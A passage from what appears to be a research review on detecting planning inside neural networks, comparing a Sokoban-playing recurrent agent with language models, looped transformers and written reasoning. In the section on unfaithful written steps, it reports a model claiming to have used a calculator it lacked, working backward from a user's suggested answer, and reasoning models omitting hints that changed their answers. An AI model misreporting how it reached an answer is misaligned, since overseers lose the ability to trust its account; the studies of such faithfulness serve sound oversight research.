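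This transformer represents several future steps and uses them to choose the next one. Because a tree has only one correct path, it never has to rate alternative solutions, so it plans without searching in the 2024 sense. It uses a chain of steps for near goals but relies partly on a rule of thumb for distant ones. Its answers look the same in both cases, and an investigator who tested only one path length would describe only part of the algorithm. The DRC's method doesn't change at a fixed depth in this way, because it can apply the same extension kernels again at the next tick, while the transformer needs a separate copy of the climbing step in every layer.

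### Why the weights could explain the DRC

Tracing studies of language models usually explain one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the "rabbit" couplet describes only what contributed to that line, so another couplet needs a new graph. By contrast, the account of the DRC describes weights, which are the same on every level. An extension kernel that moves an arrow one square to the right does so wherever the arrow is, so the researchers could read a rule from the weights and test it on any board.

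The DRC's design made this possible, because its shared kernels leave few rules to find and most of the labels come from the board and its four moves. Individual channels were also unusually easy to interpret. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a helper network to isolate features, as researchers often do with language models, its features for the next action scored 5.9 points lower on F1 than the original channels.

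In a language model, attention draws on different earlier tokens depending on the prompt. A tracing study can hold the attention pattern from one prompt fixed, but its explanation then applies only to that prompt. General explanations are still possible for models with attention, as the tree-path transformer shows. Its rule, "find the connection that ends here and copy its start", held across trees, although Brinkmann and colleagues limited their detailed analysis to one ordering of the connections. They knew the task completely and had only six heads to examine. In a large language model, researchers would first have to find the heads and features involved in a plan, then show that these follow one rule across many prompts.

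## Written reasoning as evidence of planning

When a language model works through a puzzle in writing, its candidate plans appear in the text, so researchers don't have to decode them. The model may propose a route, find it blocked and try another. If its answer depends on those steps, the text is direct evidence of search. But a model could also write such steps while reaching its answer in some other way, so researchers have to test whether the answer depends on them.

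### Text as a recurrent state

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it becomes a recurrent network when a program feeds its output back in. Each new token comes from

x(t + 1) ~ p( · | x(1), …, x(t)),

which means that the program draws it from the probabilities the network assigns, given all the tokens so far. The network p is the same each time, just as the DRC applies the same layers at every tick. In both cases, more repetitions allow a longer chain of computation.

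In a language model, that chain has to pass through the text. Information moves only upward through the layers, and it can return from the top layer to the bottom only through a written token. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore apply up to 60,000 layers in sequence, compared with 54 for the DRC after five thinking steps. The useful chain is shorter because many tokens only complete a phrase.

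The two memories differ greatly in capacity. At each tick, the DRC passes on at least 6,144 continuous numbers (32 for each of 64 squares in each of three layers). A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A language model compensates by writing many tokens and keeping them all, so it can attend to any earlier word, whereas the DRC must carry forward whatever it will need later. However, the language model cannot erase what it has written. A dead end fades from the DRC's state once pruned, but a rejected route stays in the text, and the model has to take account of the later sentence rejecting it.

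Another difference is that a language model usually samples its tokens at random, so two attempts at the same puzzle can go different ways, whereas the board and the current state fully determine the DRC's next update. Experimenters can make use of this randomness by rerunning the reasoning from any sentence, since supplying the same text up to that point restores all of the model's activations. The text can also be read without a probe, although it doesn't reveal what the model computes from it.

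### Removing and resampling steps

The simplest test of a written reasoning step is to delete or rewrite it and see whether the answer changes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies found many steps can be removed without much loss of accuracy. The model may not have needed those steps, or it may have worked out the missing content again.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model continue from each point in its reasoning. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. From 1,000 maths problems, they chose ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences each.

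For each sentence S, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence T in its place and carried on. They defined the importance of S as

D( p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A) ),

where p(A) is the distribution of final answers with S in place and p(A′) is the distribution without it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log [ P(a) / Q(a) ],

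which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The condition on T is necessary because the model often writes almost the same sentence again. T counted as different if its similarity in meaning to S, measured with a text-embedding model, was below the median for the dataset.

Sentences that set out a plan and sentences that expressed doubt or backtracked changed the final answer more than calculations or recalled facts did, although calculations were about twice as common as either of the first two types. A calculation can be essential and still have low importance by this measure, because once the preceding text has set it up, the model performs it in nearly every continuation.

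In one problem, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by assuming four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. As the model pursued its first approach, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily. At the thirteenth sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. When its two answers later disagreed, it rechecked the arithmetic and found the leading zero.

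This is good evidence that a written decision can redirect the steps after it. However, it comes from only ten problems, which the researchers chose because the outcome was uncertain. No sentence could score highly on a problem that the model always solves. Also, a "plan" here is a choice of method, such as converting to decimal, rather than a sequence of moves as in Sokoban.

Two tests of the model's internal workings partly agreed with these results. Some attention heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and they attend more to plans, doubts and checks than to calculations. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. But the attention a sentence received from them correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences (0.22), and the sentence's position in the text may account for some of that correlation.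 In the other test, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured the change in the model's predictions for each later sentence. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but again weakly, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

Resampling a single sentence can also underestimate how much its content matters. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that reasoning models often regenerate a key idea after an experimenter removes it. It measures this *resilience* by how many times the experimenter must intervene to keep the idea out. It also proposes a stricter measure of importance, which compares the answers with those from continuations where the idea never appears. The Sokoban agent likewise soon recomputes its old plan after a single edit. In both systems, if an intervention doesn't change the behavior, the plan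 may have been easy to rebuild.

### Answers available before the reasoning

If a model already has its answer before it starts to write, the reasoning may be an explanation added afterwards. One way to check is to interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at every sentence. By this measure, calculations mattered most, because the model often can't give the answer until it completes one. The test shows when a model can report a result, which may be long after the decision that led to it. In the binary problem, it missed the turning point at the thirteenth sentence, because the model was on course for the right answer but could not yet state it, so its forced answers were wrong.

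Probes like those of Dong and colleagues might predict the model's answer before the text states it, but that wouldn't show that the text was unnecessary. A better experiment would decode the answer early and then replace a later step with one that leads to a different answer. If the model followed the new step, its answer would depend on the text, but if it still gave the decoded answer, the text would have little effect.

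A model may not need to write out its reasoning for short problems. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph showed that features for Texas contributed to the answer, "Austin", as did a more direct route from "Dallas". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The model had worked out the intermediate step in a single forward pass, so writing "Dallas is in Texas" first would have added little.

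On longer problems, models can do much better when they reason before answering. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of mazes and asked for a shortest path, or a statement that there was none. OpenAI's interface lets users set how much a model reasons before answering. Of 100 mazes, GPT-5.5 solved 15 with no reasoning, 92 with low effort and 96 with medium effort. Eight of the 15 it solved without reasoning were practice mazes with few or no walls, so it solved only seven of the other 92 mazes that way.

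Reasoning also made a large difference in recognising impossible mazes, which requires ruling out every route. GPT-5.4 wrongly reported a path in 25 of 28 impossible mazes without reasoning, but in only six with medium reasoning effort. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) found an even larger gain on 300 logic puzzles, where GPT-5.2 gave 81 times as many correct answers at the highest effort as with no reasoning. The true gain may be larger still, because 35% of requests at the highest effort failed before returning any answer.

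These comparisons use the same model and the same puzzles, so they are the closest counterpart to adding thinking steps in Sokoban. The DRC gained only about 5% from extra time because it already did most of its planning in its ordinary ticks. GPT-5.5 solved hardly any real mazes without reasoning first. The filler experiments showed that extra tokens can help a little whatever they contain, but those gains were much smaller, though they were measured on other tasks. It is therefore very unlikely that GPT-5.5 had worked out the path before it began to reason.

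### Written steps that do not match the computation

A model can depend on its written reasoning and still misreport how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three short solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku with the computation shown in each one's attribution graph. In the first, Haiku wrote that the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. The graph showed that it computed this from the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation.

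The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku has no straightforward way to calculate. It gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The third problem was to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku worked backward from this suggestion, dividing 4 by 5, and gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

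The third solution doesn't describe Haiku's reasoning well, but it is rather good evidence of planning. The model represented an endpoint and chose an earlier step to lead to it, as it did when it wrote a line to end in "rabbit". So a model whose written reasoning is unfaithful may still be planning. It may have already fixed the conclusion and be planning the text.

Three examples can't show how often this happens. Chen, Benton and colleagues measured one kind of omission in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates probably depend on the hint and the training. The questions were also ones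 a model can answer without much reasoning. A model can't solve a long maze that way unless someone supplies the path, so its written steps are more likely to be the ones it used.

Training can also produce text that resembles search. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write out what would follow from each possible move in Sokoban and in the number puzzle 2048. To make the training examples, they ran a tree search in the real game and gave the resulting futures to a language model, which compared them and chose a move. They then rewrote this material as a short explanation, removing the search records and backtracking. The examples therefore describe a comparison of moves, but the outcomes being compared came from running the game.

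A model trained this way has to predict those outcomes itself, and it may get them wrong while still writing what reads like a careful comparison. On new Sokoban levels, the training raised the average number of boxes placed on targets from 0.39 to 0.72. Training another version on the same moves without the explanations would show how much of that gain came from the written look-ahead. Researchers could also check each predicted outcome against the rules of the game, which is easy in a puzzle but seldom possible in ordinary prose.

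### Backtracking and plan revision

Bush and colleagues compare how their Sokoban agent revises its plans to the "aha moments" of DeepSeek-R1, when the model stops during its written reasoning and corrects itself. Both systems learned mainly by reinforcement learning. In the corridor levels, the Sokoban agent dropped a planned push when it conflicted with another box's route. A language model that writes "wait" and changes its approach may be revising a plan in a similar way, or it may have learned that solutions tend to contain such words.

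Backtracking does not always help a model solve problems. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Before training, the model often backtracked in a valid form, but this did not help it solve the puzzles. Training on correct solutions alone raised its success rate to 29.4% and nearly eliminated backtracking. Training on failed attempts and their corrections raised the rate to 50.4%.

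Most of the benefit in the last result must have come from something other than backtracking. Over three runs, the version trained on corrections solved nearly 700 tasks that the other version did not, and backtracking helped in only slightly more than 11% of them. The model may have learned from the failures which moves to avoid, and so had less need to go back.

In *Thought Anchors*, by contrast, sentences that expressed doubt or backtracked had some of the largest effects on the answer. The two results are compatible because the maths model had learned from the output of a strong reasoning model, and its doubts often led it to try a different method. The untrained Blocksworld model could backtrack, but its next choice was no better. How often a model backtracks is therefore a poor measure of planning, and it is better to compare how well the model does after backtracking with how well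 it would have done by carrying on.

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues identified directions that control planning and backtracking in reasoning models, and changed the models' activations along them. This shows that the network represents a tendency to backtrack, but not that it represents the plan it is abandoning or has predicted where that plan would lead.

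The evidence for revision in the DRC is more specific. Researchers could decode the old plan, watch it change as the conflict became apparent, and keep a dead end alive by reversing the negative activation at the wall. To make the comparison with language models more than a resemblance, similar experiments would use a puzzle in text form, where the correct moves are known:

1. Decode the planned route before the model writes that it is changing course, and test whether the route changes in the activations first.
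2. Keep the reasoning so far but remove the obstacle from the puzzle. If the model backtracks because it has found the route blocked, it should now carry on.
3. Find the internal signal that the route has failed and suppress it. The model should then continue into the obstacle, as the DRC did.

The second experiment needs no access to activations, so anyone could run it on a model whose reasoning is visible. It would show whether the model writes "wait" in response to the obstacle or just every few lines regardless. But a model would still pass if it detected the obstacle only from the text it had already written, so the other two experiments are needed to test whether the revision begins inside the network.

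### Search written out in mazes

Claude Opus 4.6's visible reasoning about Rodríguez Salgado's mazes comes close to the strict definition of search, because the model wrote out several candidate paths, gave each a value and chose between them. It first copied the picture into rows of walls and open squares. It then tried a path, found a wall in the way, listed other paths, counted their steps and kept one that took 11 moves.

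The path was wrong because Opus 4.6 had misread the picture, copying an 8-by-8 maze as 10 by 10. When Rodríguez Salgado gave the later Opus 4.7 the correct grid as text, with the same low reasoning effort, its score rose from 31 to 90 out of 100. Most of its failures on pictures therefore came from misreading the maze rather than failing to find a path.

Rodríguez Salgado concludes that all the models search step by step in this way. The evidence is much stronger for the Claude models, whose reasoning was visible, than for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5, the argument rests mainly on its higher scores when it reasoned more and its failures in the largest mazes. It solved four of ten 20-by-20 mazes, three of which had no path.

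The study attributes these failures to the limit on output length, but the model ran out of tokens in only two of the six. In another, it wrongly reported that no path existed. In the other three, it gave the right path length, but its path was not in the answer key. The key holds at most 50 shortest paths for each maze, so some of these paths may have been correct but missing from it.

Visible reasoning also does not prove that a comparison determined the choice. An experimenter could change Opus 4.6's written step count for one route, for example from 15 to 9, and let the model continue. If it then switched to that route, the written count would have guided its choice. This would directly test evaluation, the part of search that has been hardest to establish in the DRC and in Leela.

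### Language models playing Sokoban

Recent reasoning models can solve Sokoban levels that earlier language models could not. In *Thinking by Doing*, Shu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested several language models on 256 generated levels in November 2025. Each model had to give its whole solution in one response, without seeing the effects of its moves. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, solved 2%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 61%, GPT-5 solved 97% and o3 solved 99%.

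The success rate depends heavily on the levels, as the results for GPT-5 show.

| Levels | Study | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|
| 256 generated levels | Shu and colleagues | 97% solved |
| The same type on larger boards | Shu and colleagues | 91% solved |
| The same type with more boxes | Shu and colleagues | 88% solved |
| 45 competition-style tasks | Corrêa and colleagues | 33% solved |
| Straight corridors with one box | *End-to-end PDDL Planning* | 34% solved |

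The 45 competition-style tasks come from the 2026 revision of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). Each contains 1 to 78 boxes, and a standard planning program needed up to 860 steps for those it solved. The models received each task as a formal description and could not use tools. GPT-4.1 solved none of the tasks, DeepSeek-R1 solved 10, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15. Three specialised planning programs each solved between 17 and 22.

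To test whether the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the descriptions with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved 14, GPT-5 solved 7 and DeepSeek-R1 solved none. In its written reasoning, Gemini often still identified the game as Sokoban from the structure of the rules. What it had learned about Sokoban may therefore have raised its score, but it could not simply have remembered the solutions, because each task was new.

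The corridor result seems strange at first because the levels contain no choices. The player stands at one end, the target is at the other, and the box is between them, so the solution is to keep moving in the same direction. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) introduced the test with corridors of 5 to 100 squares. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B all became much less reliable when the solution needed more than about 25 moves. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports averages of about 13% for GPT-5-mini and 34% for GPT-5.

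Monti and colleagues attribute most of the errors to counting. The map is a long row of identical characters, and the model must output exactly the right number of moves. If it has a chance q of losing count at each square, it succeeds on a corridor of ℓ squares with probability

(1 − q)^ℓ.

With q = 2%, the formula gives 60% for 25 squares, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. It predicts that scores fall from the start, but the measured scores held up on short corridors and then dropped quickly, so the chance of an error probably rises as the corridor gets longer. On long corridors, the models also tended to repeat the same action or line of reasoning until they reached the token limit.

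The paper suggests that these failures reflect inherent limits of the models' architecture, which more reasoning may not overcome. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results on real puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues report that models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps in other planning tasks, where the description names every object and the model doesn't have to count a row of symbols. The corridor test is better seen as a test of whether a model can keep its place in a long text.

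The DRC also fails on long but easy routes, but it does so because its plan weakens with distance. A language model's written steps don't fade, but the model can miscount them or lose track of which one it has reached. Similar failures on long routes are therefore not evidence that the two systems plan in the same way.

Small language models can learn to play Sokoban too. Shu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 by reinforcement learning. Throughout training, one copy had to write its entire solution at once. Another could try moves and see the results, but it got fewer chances to do so as training went on. At test time, both had to solve each level in a single response.

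| | Standard levels | Larger boards | More boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Trained on whole solutions | 49.1% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Trained with gradually fewer trials | 78.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% |

The copy trained on whole solutions learned little that worked on harder levels. The other copy did well without seeing the effects of its moves, so it apparently learned to predict them. Like the DRC, it learned to work out in advance what it could otherwise discover only by acting. This copy's training also rewarded solutions with few wasted moves, but that reward accounted for only part of the improvement. Nobody has yet reported whether this model has an internal map of planned pushes.

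The available success rates aren't comparable between the two kinds of system, because the DRC trained only on Sokoban, the large language models had no special training for the levels they received, and the levels came from different collections. Most of these tests also predate the strongest current models. Migdał and Grabowski found in *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that both models solved almost every level in the first two stages of Baba Is You, a block-pushing game in which the player can change the rules, although they took much longer than people do.

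A fairer comparison would test both the DRC and a language model on the corridor levels that Bush and colleagues built, in which the obvious push blocks the way to the second box. The DRC needed more thinking steps for longer corridors. With a language model, an experimenter could measure how much reasoning each corridor needs and find the first sentence that mentions the conflict. If the written reasoning prevents the obvious push, resampling that sentence should bring the push back. If the model still avoids the push, the experimenter could look for the plan in the model's activations before that sentence.

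## Networks with recurrence but no board, or a board but no recurrence

The DRC is both recurrent and board-aligned, while an ordinary language model is neither. If a method works on the DRC but not on a language model, either difference could be the reason. Networks with only one of the two properties help show which it is. Here, a network is recurrent if it repeatedly applies the same weights to its own activations. This excludes written reasoning, where the loop passes through text.

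| | Board-aligned | Not board-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | DRC agents; recurrent solvers of Sudoku and mazes | Looped language models; models that reason in continuous vectors |
| Not recurrent | Feedforward Sokoban agents; Leela's policy network | Ordinary language models, including those trained on lists of game moves |

### Sokoban without recurrence

Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. each trained a ResNet to play Sokoban. A ResNet is a convolutional network that passes the board once through a stack of different layers and carries no information over to the next move. Bush et al.'s ResNet has 24 blocks of layers. Like their DRC, it has 32 channels and was trained for 250 million steps.

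One-square probes worked on this network. Their accuracy rose until about the tenth block for box pushes and the sixteenth for the agent's own steps, then fell. The network therefore seems to determine the boxes' routes first and the agent's route afterwards. The later decline in accuracy resembles the one at Leela's last layer and probably has the same cause.

For four levels, the researchers drew the box plan decoded after each of the first ten blocks. In two levels, the plan was correct by the tenth block. In one of these, the earliest plan sent two boxes to the same target, and later blocks redirected one of them to a target further away. The DRC revises its plans in a similar way, but across ticks instead of layers. Four levels are too few to show how often this kind of revision happens.

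Steering also worked. On the two-route levels, with vectors four times as strong as the probe's own, edits in the first block were very successful for both kinds of route. The best layer for steering was different from the best layer for probing, since probes were more accurate in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a first plan in the first block and then refines it. An edit there can also influence the 23 blocks that follow, while a late edit has little computation left to influence.

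The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has nine larger blocks and 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as their DRC. Probes for box directions had an F1 score of 84.5% on the ResNet and 86.4% on the DRC, but the scores are not directly comparable because the ResNet probe used 1,024 numbers per square instead of 192 and was tested on medium levels instead of hard ones. Probes on single layers of the ResNet reached only 63.9%, so different layers may hold different parts of the plan. The full probe predicted 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead, compared with at least 90% for the DRC. The paper's introduction describes the ResNet's plan as causal, but its appendix reports only probes, so the causal evidence for ResNets comes from the other group's agent.

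The ResNet has no memory, so two findings from the DRC did not replicate in it. Its decoded plan did not improve from one game step to the next, and it cannot pace to gain time. It also played worse, solving 59.4% of medium levels against the DRC's 76.6%.

Leela belongs in the same cell of the table, and probing, patching and ablation all worked on it. But Leela learned from a search and the ResNets did not, so the ResNets are better evidence that a network without recurrence can learn to plan from reward alone. Nobody seems to have written a chosen future move into Leela's activations either, as Bush and colleagues wrote arrows into their ResNet.

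### Less recurrence on the same board

DRC(1,1) has one layer and runs it once per game step. It carries its state from step to step, so it can use thinking steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that it does. Its decoded plan grew longer and more accurate during these steps, and it stopped pushing the first boxes too early. Thinking steps also removed more than 60% of its early pacing, compared with about 75% for DRC(3,3).

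DRC(1,1) makes shorter plans than DRC(3,3), however. The box probe predicted near-future moves well and distant ones less well. The paper gives the probe's F1 score as 72.3% in the text and 60% in a figure caption, both below the score for DRC(3,3). Extra time helped DRC(3,3) solve levels with longer solutions, but it did not help DRC(1,1) do so. Some of this weakness may come from training, because the group could not match the learning curve that Guez and colleagues published for DRC(1,1), and the network's results varied a lot between runs.

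DRC(1,1) plays worse than the ResNet, but it gains from thinking steps and the ResNet can't. The gain therefore depends on carrying a state forward, not on how well a network plays or plans.

Bush and colleagues varied the kind of recurrence while keeping the number of layer applications per move at nine. DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times, and DRC(9,1) runs nine separate layers once. Both trained for 100 million steps. With five thinking steps, DRC(9,1) solved 5.3% more medium levels, so the effect does not require repeated ticks within a game step. A better plan does not always produce a measurable gain in levels solved. The decoded plan of DRC(1,9) clearly improved over the 45 extra ticks, but the network solved only 0.8% more levels, or about eight in 1,000.

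| Network | Box plan decoded | Steering on two-route levels | Thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Yes | Worked | Plan and success rate improved |
| DRC(1,9) | Yes | Worked, less well for boxes | Plan improved, success rate hardly did |
| DRC(9,1) | Yes, in three of nine layers | Worked with stronger vectors | Plan and success rate improved |
| DRC(1,1) | Yes, mainly for near moves | Not reported | Plan and success rate improved |
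| ResNet (Bush and colleagues) | Yes | Worked with stronger vectors | Not possible |
| ResNet (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Yes | Not reported | Not possible |

In DRC(9,1), probes decoded box pushes slightly better from the eighth layer than from the sixth, but edits to the box plan worked much better in the sixth. As with the ResNet, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to where an edit would work.

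### Mini PacMan and other grids

The DRC's design suits Sokoban, where each square depends mostly on its neighbours and nothing moves unless the player does. To test their methods in another game, Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan. The agent moves around a 13-by-13 maze, eats food and avoids ghosts that chase it. For 20 turns after the agent eats a pill, the ghosts flee and the agent can eat them.

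The probe that had worked in Sokoban, which predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square, decoded little. After some experimentation, the researchers limited the label to the next 16 steps, and probes could then decode which squares the agent would visit. One-square probes did this almost as well as nine-square probes. Nine-square probes were much better at decoding the direction of each visit, so the network may spread that information over neighbouring squares or may not represent it directly.

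The unlimited label probably failed because it fits the game badly. An agent that has to eat all the food will eventually return to most squares, and it can't know from which side it will enter them until it knows where the ghosts will be. A researcher who had stopped after the first label would have reported no plan. But the successful label was found by trial and error, and these results are preliminary. Bush and colleagues report no experiments with steering or thinking steps for this agent. Testing thinking steps would require changing the game so that the ghosts stand still while the agent waits.

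A recurrent network that works on a board does not always benefit from more computation. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network of 27 million parameters that fills in whole Sudoku grids and mazes. On very hard Sudokus, the network kept a solution once it reached one. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) then tested it on almost complete grids, with one row or even one cell missing. It often found the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one, and its answers stayed stable only about 75% of the time. The network had been trained on hard puzzles, so these easy ones were unfamiliar.

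The intermediate states of such a solver are drafts of its final answer, so they are easier to read than a plan for moves. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026), the hidden states changed most in the early steps, especially on mazes. The paper treats decoding these states as observational and uses perturbations to test which squares affect later updates.

### Games written as lists of moves

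A language model can also learn a board game from text. Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to continue lists of Othello moves without being given the board or the rules. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

Othello-GPT's tokens are moves, so no position in the network corresponds to a square, and researchers had to find the board by probing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Li and colleagues first used nonlinear probes, which might have worked out the board themselves. Later work showed that linear probes were enough if each disc was labeled "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". Editing the decoded board made the model predict moves that were legal on the edited board, so the model uses this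 information.

The result extends beyond one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the board layout. Karvonen (2024) trained models on written records of chess games. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), linear probes could locate the pieces, and the models also represented how strong the players were.

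*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) describes a way to test what such a model has learned about the position without access to its activations. The researcher gives the model a list of moves followed by the starting square of one more move, such as f1, where a bishop stands. If the model predicts a destination that no bishop could reach from f1, it may not represent the piece there as a bishop.

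All of these methods recover the present position. None of these studies decoded the moves a model would make later, and no published study seems to have done so for a model trained on lists of moves. Othello-GPT would be a poor model to test for this, because a model can predict legal moves without planning any. A model trained on games between good chess players is more promising, because its training text contains the results of their planning.

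The probe for Leela's third move would need some changes because it compares activations at different squares, whereas a move-list model has one set of activations for each token. A researcher would have to choose a token, probably the last one of the latest move. The chess probes in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) already decode the board from such tokens. A second probe, given only the decoded board, would be the baseline. If the full activations predicted the model's third move much better than the decoded board did, the model would probably have computed something about the future. The researcher would then need to show that editing this information changes the present move. Without that, the result would be no stronger than the early evidence from future-token probes on ordinary text.

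### Looped language models

Looped language models rerun a block of layers before producing each token, which lets them do more sequential computation without adding parameters or generating extra text. An experimenter can read the network's state after every iteration, as with the DRC's ticks.

The most detailed results come from small models and an artificial task. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, arranged 16 points in a ring and listed the connections between them in random order. Given a starting point s and a number of hops H, the model has to name the point

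π^H(s),

where π(s) is the point that follows s, and π^H means taking that step H times. The model never writes the points in between, and training never rewards it for representing them.

A model with a block of four layers, run eight times, learned the task in all five training runs. A network with 32 separate layers and eight times as many parameters failed in all five at the same learning rate, but succeeded in four of five at a lower one. Sesodia and colleagues then trained probes to decode each intermediate point after every layer. They scored the probes by

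selectivity = accuracy with the true labels − accuracy with shuffled labels,

and counted a point as decodable when this reached 0.5.

In the looped model, the points became decodable in order, at roughly one per iteration. On a four-hop problem, the 32-layer network that had learned the task had no decodable intermediate point in its first 25 layers. All three points and the answer became decodable between layers 26 and 30. Recurrence thus made the steps easier to observe by spreading them out. It isn't strictly necessary for gradual steps, because a network with separate layers also showed them when trained with an extra prediction target at three intermediate layers.

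The number of hops per iteration varies. A model trained with four iterations completed several hops in each. A model with 16 iterations took about one hop per iteration in two of the three runs examined, and finished an eight-hop problem by the twelfth iteration.

The looped model also keeps less of its route than the DRC, where arrows for the whole route are present at once. Each point remained decodable for only about two iterations after the model moved past it, so a probe used only at the end would miss most of the route. The ring also has no alternative routes, and the model outputs only the last point, so its computation is closer to simulating a sequence of moves than to holding a plan.

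To test whether the model uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues replaced its activations with those from a prompt with the same ring but a different starting point. In two of three runs, the model always gave the other prompt's answer to six-hop problems when they did this after the second iteration or later, so the remaining iterations must have completed the other route. In the third run, this happened only from the sixth iteration, when the route was probably almost finished.

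A harder test used a prompt with a different ring. If the copied state represents only the current point, the model should continue from that point around its own ring, but it did so in only one of five runs. The copied activations affect the answer, but they may contain more than the current point, or store it in a form that depends on the ring.

Evidence from larger looped models is weaker. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, on arithmetic. It tracked the ranks of the intermediate and final results across iterations and found limited evidence of step-by-step reasoning. The findings depended on the choice of layer and decoding method. More iterations brought only marginal gains, far smaller than those from written reasoning.

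Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the earlier study might have missed Huginn's steps because it decoded activations with the model's own output layers and trained no probes. In the ring task, that kind of decoding followed every hop in only one training run for each number of iterations, while probes succeeded in most runs. Sesodia and colleagues also suggest that the steps might not have formed, because Huginn's training used a random number of iterations and backpropagated through only the last eight.

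*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) compared eight models with 1.3 to 3.5 billion parameters. For each token a model wrote, the study identified the first iteration after which the most probable token no longer changed. In six models, 76% to 89% of tokens were settled after one iteration. Only Huginn's tokens settled gradually, with 33% settled after one iteration and 90% only after 8 to 11 of the 16.

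Running the Ouro models for more than the four iterations used in training did not help. In the smaller base model, accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt fell from 60.5% with four iterations to 58.0% with six. The models also changed their top choice about as often on harder maths problems as on easier ones, whereas the DRC gained more from extra time on harder levels. Training may explain the contrast. The DRC carries its state through a whole game, so it learns to keep updating for many ticks, while Ouro is trained with exactly four iterations.

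Iterations after a token is settled can still be useful. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) extended the change between an early prediction and the final one in the same direction. This raised Ouro's average score on maths problems by five to seven points, mostly by changing close decisions.

These measurements concern only the next token, so they provide little evidence about planning. A model could choose the next word immediately and use the remaining iterations to prepare later words. To test this, a researcher could train probes to detect an upcoming rhyme after each iteration, then change the rhyme at one iteration and check whether later iterations keep the change. Neither experiment seems to have been done yet.

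### Reasoning in continuous vectors

A model can also reason over several positions without writing words. In the Coconut method, the model's final activations at one position replace a word as the input at the next. These activations could in principle represent several candidate steps at once, so they are a good place to look for search.

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) tested whether a model uses the contents of these vectors. He trained Qwen3-14B to play chess from a text description of the position, gradually replacing its written explanations with vectors. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Replacing the vectors with a single fixed vector, or with random noise of similar size, did not measurably change the model's performance. Removing them made it slightly worse. Setting them to zero reduced the share of legal moves to 1% before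 reinforcement learning and 9% after it.

The replacements other than zeros show that the model did not need the vectors' particular content. If Kshirsagar had only set the vectors to zero, the collapse would have looked like proof that the model depended on its silent reasoning. The model still made illegal moves 39% of the time, and training did not improve its agreement with a chess engine's best move, so there may have been no plan to find. The result therefore doesn't show that stronger models ignore such vectors.

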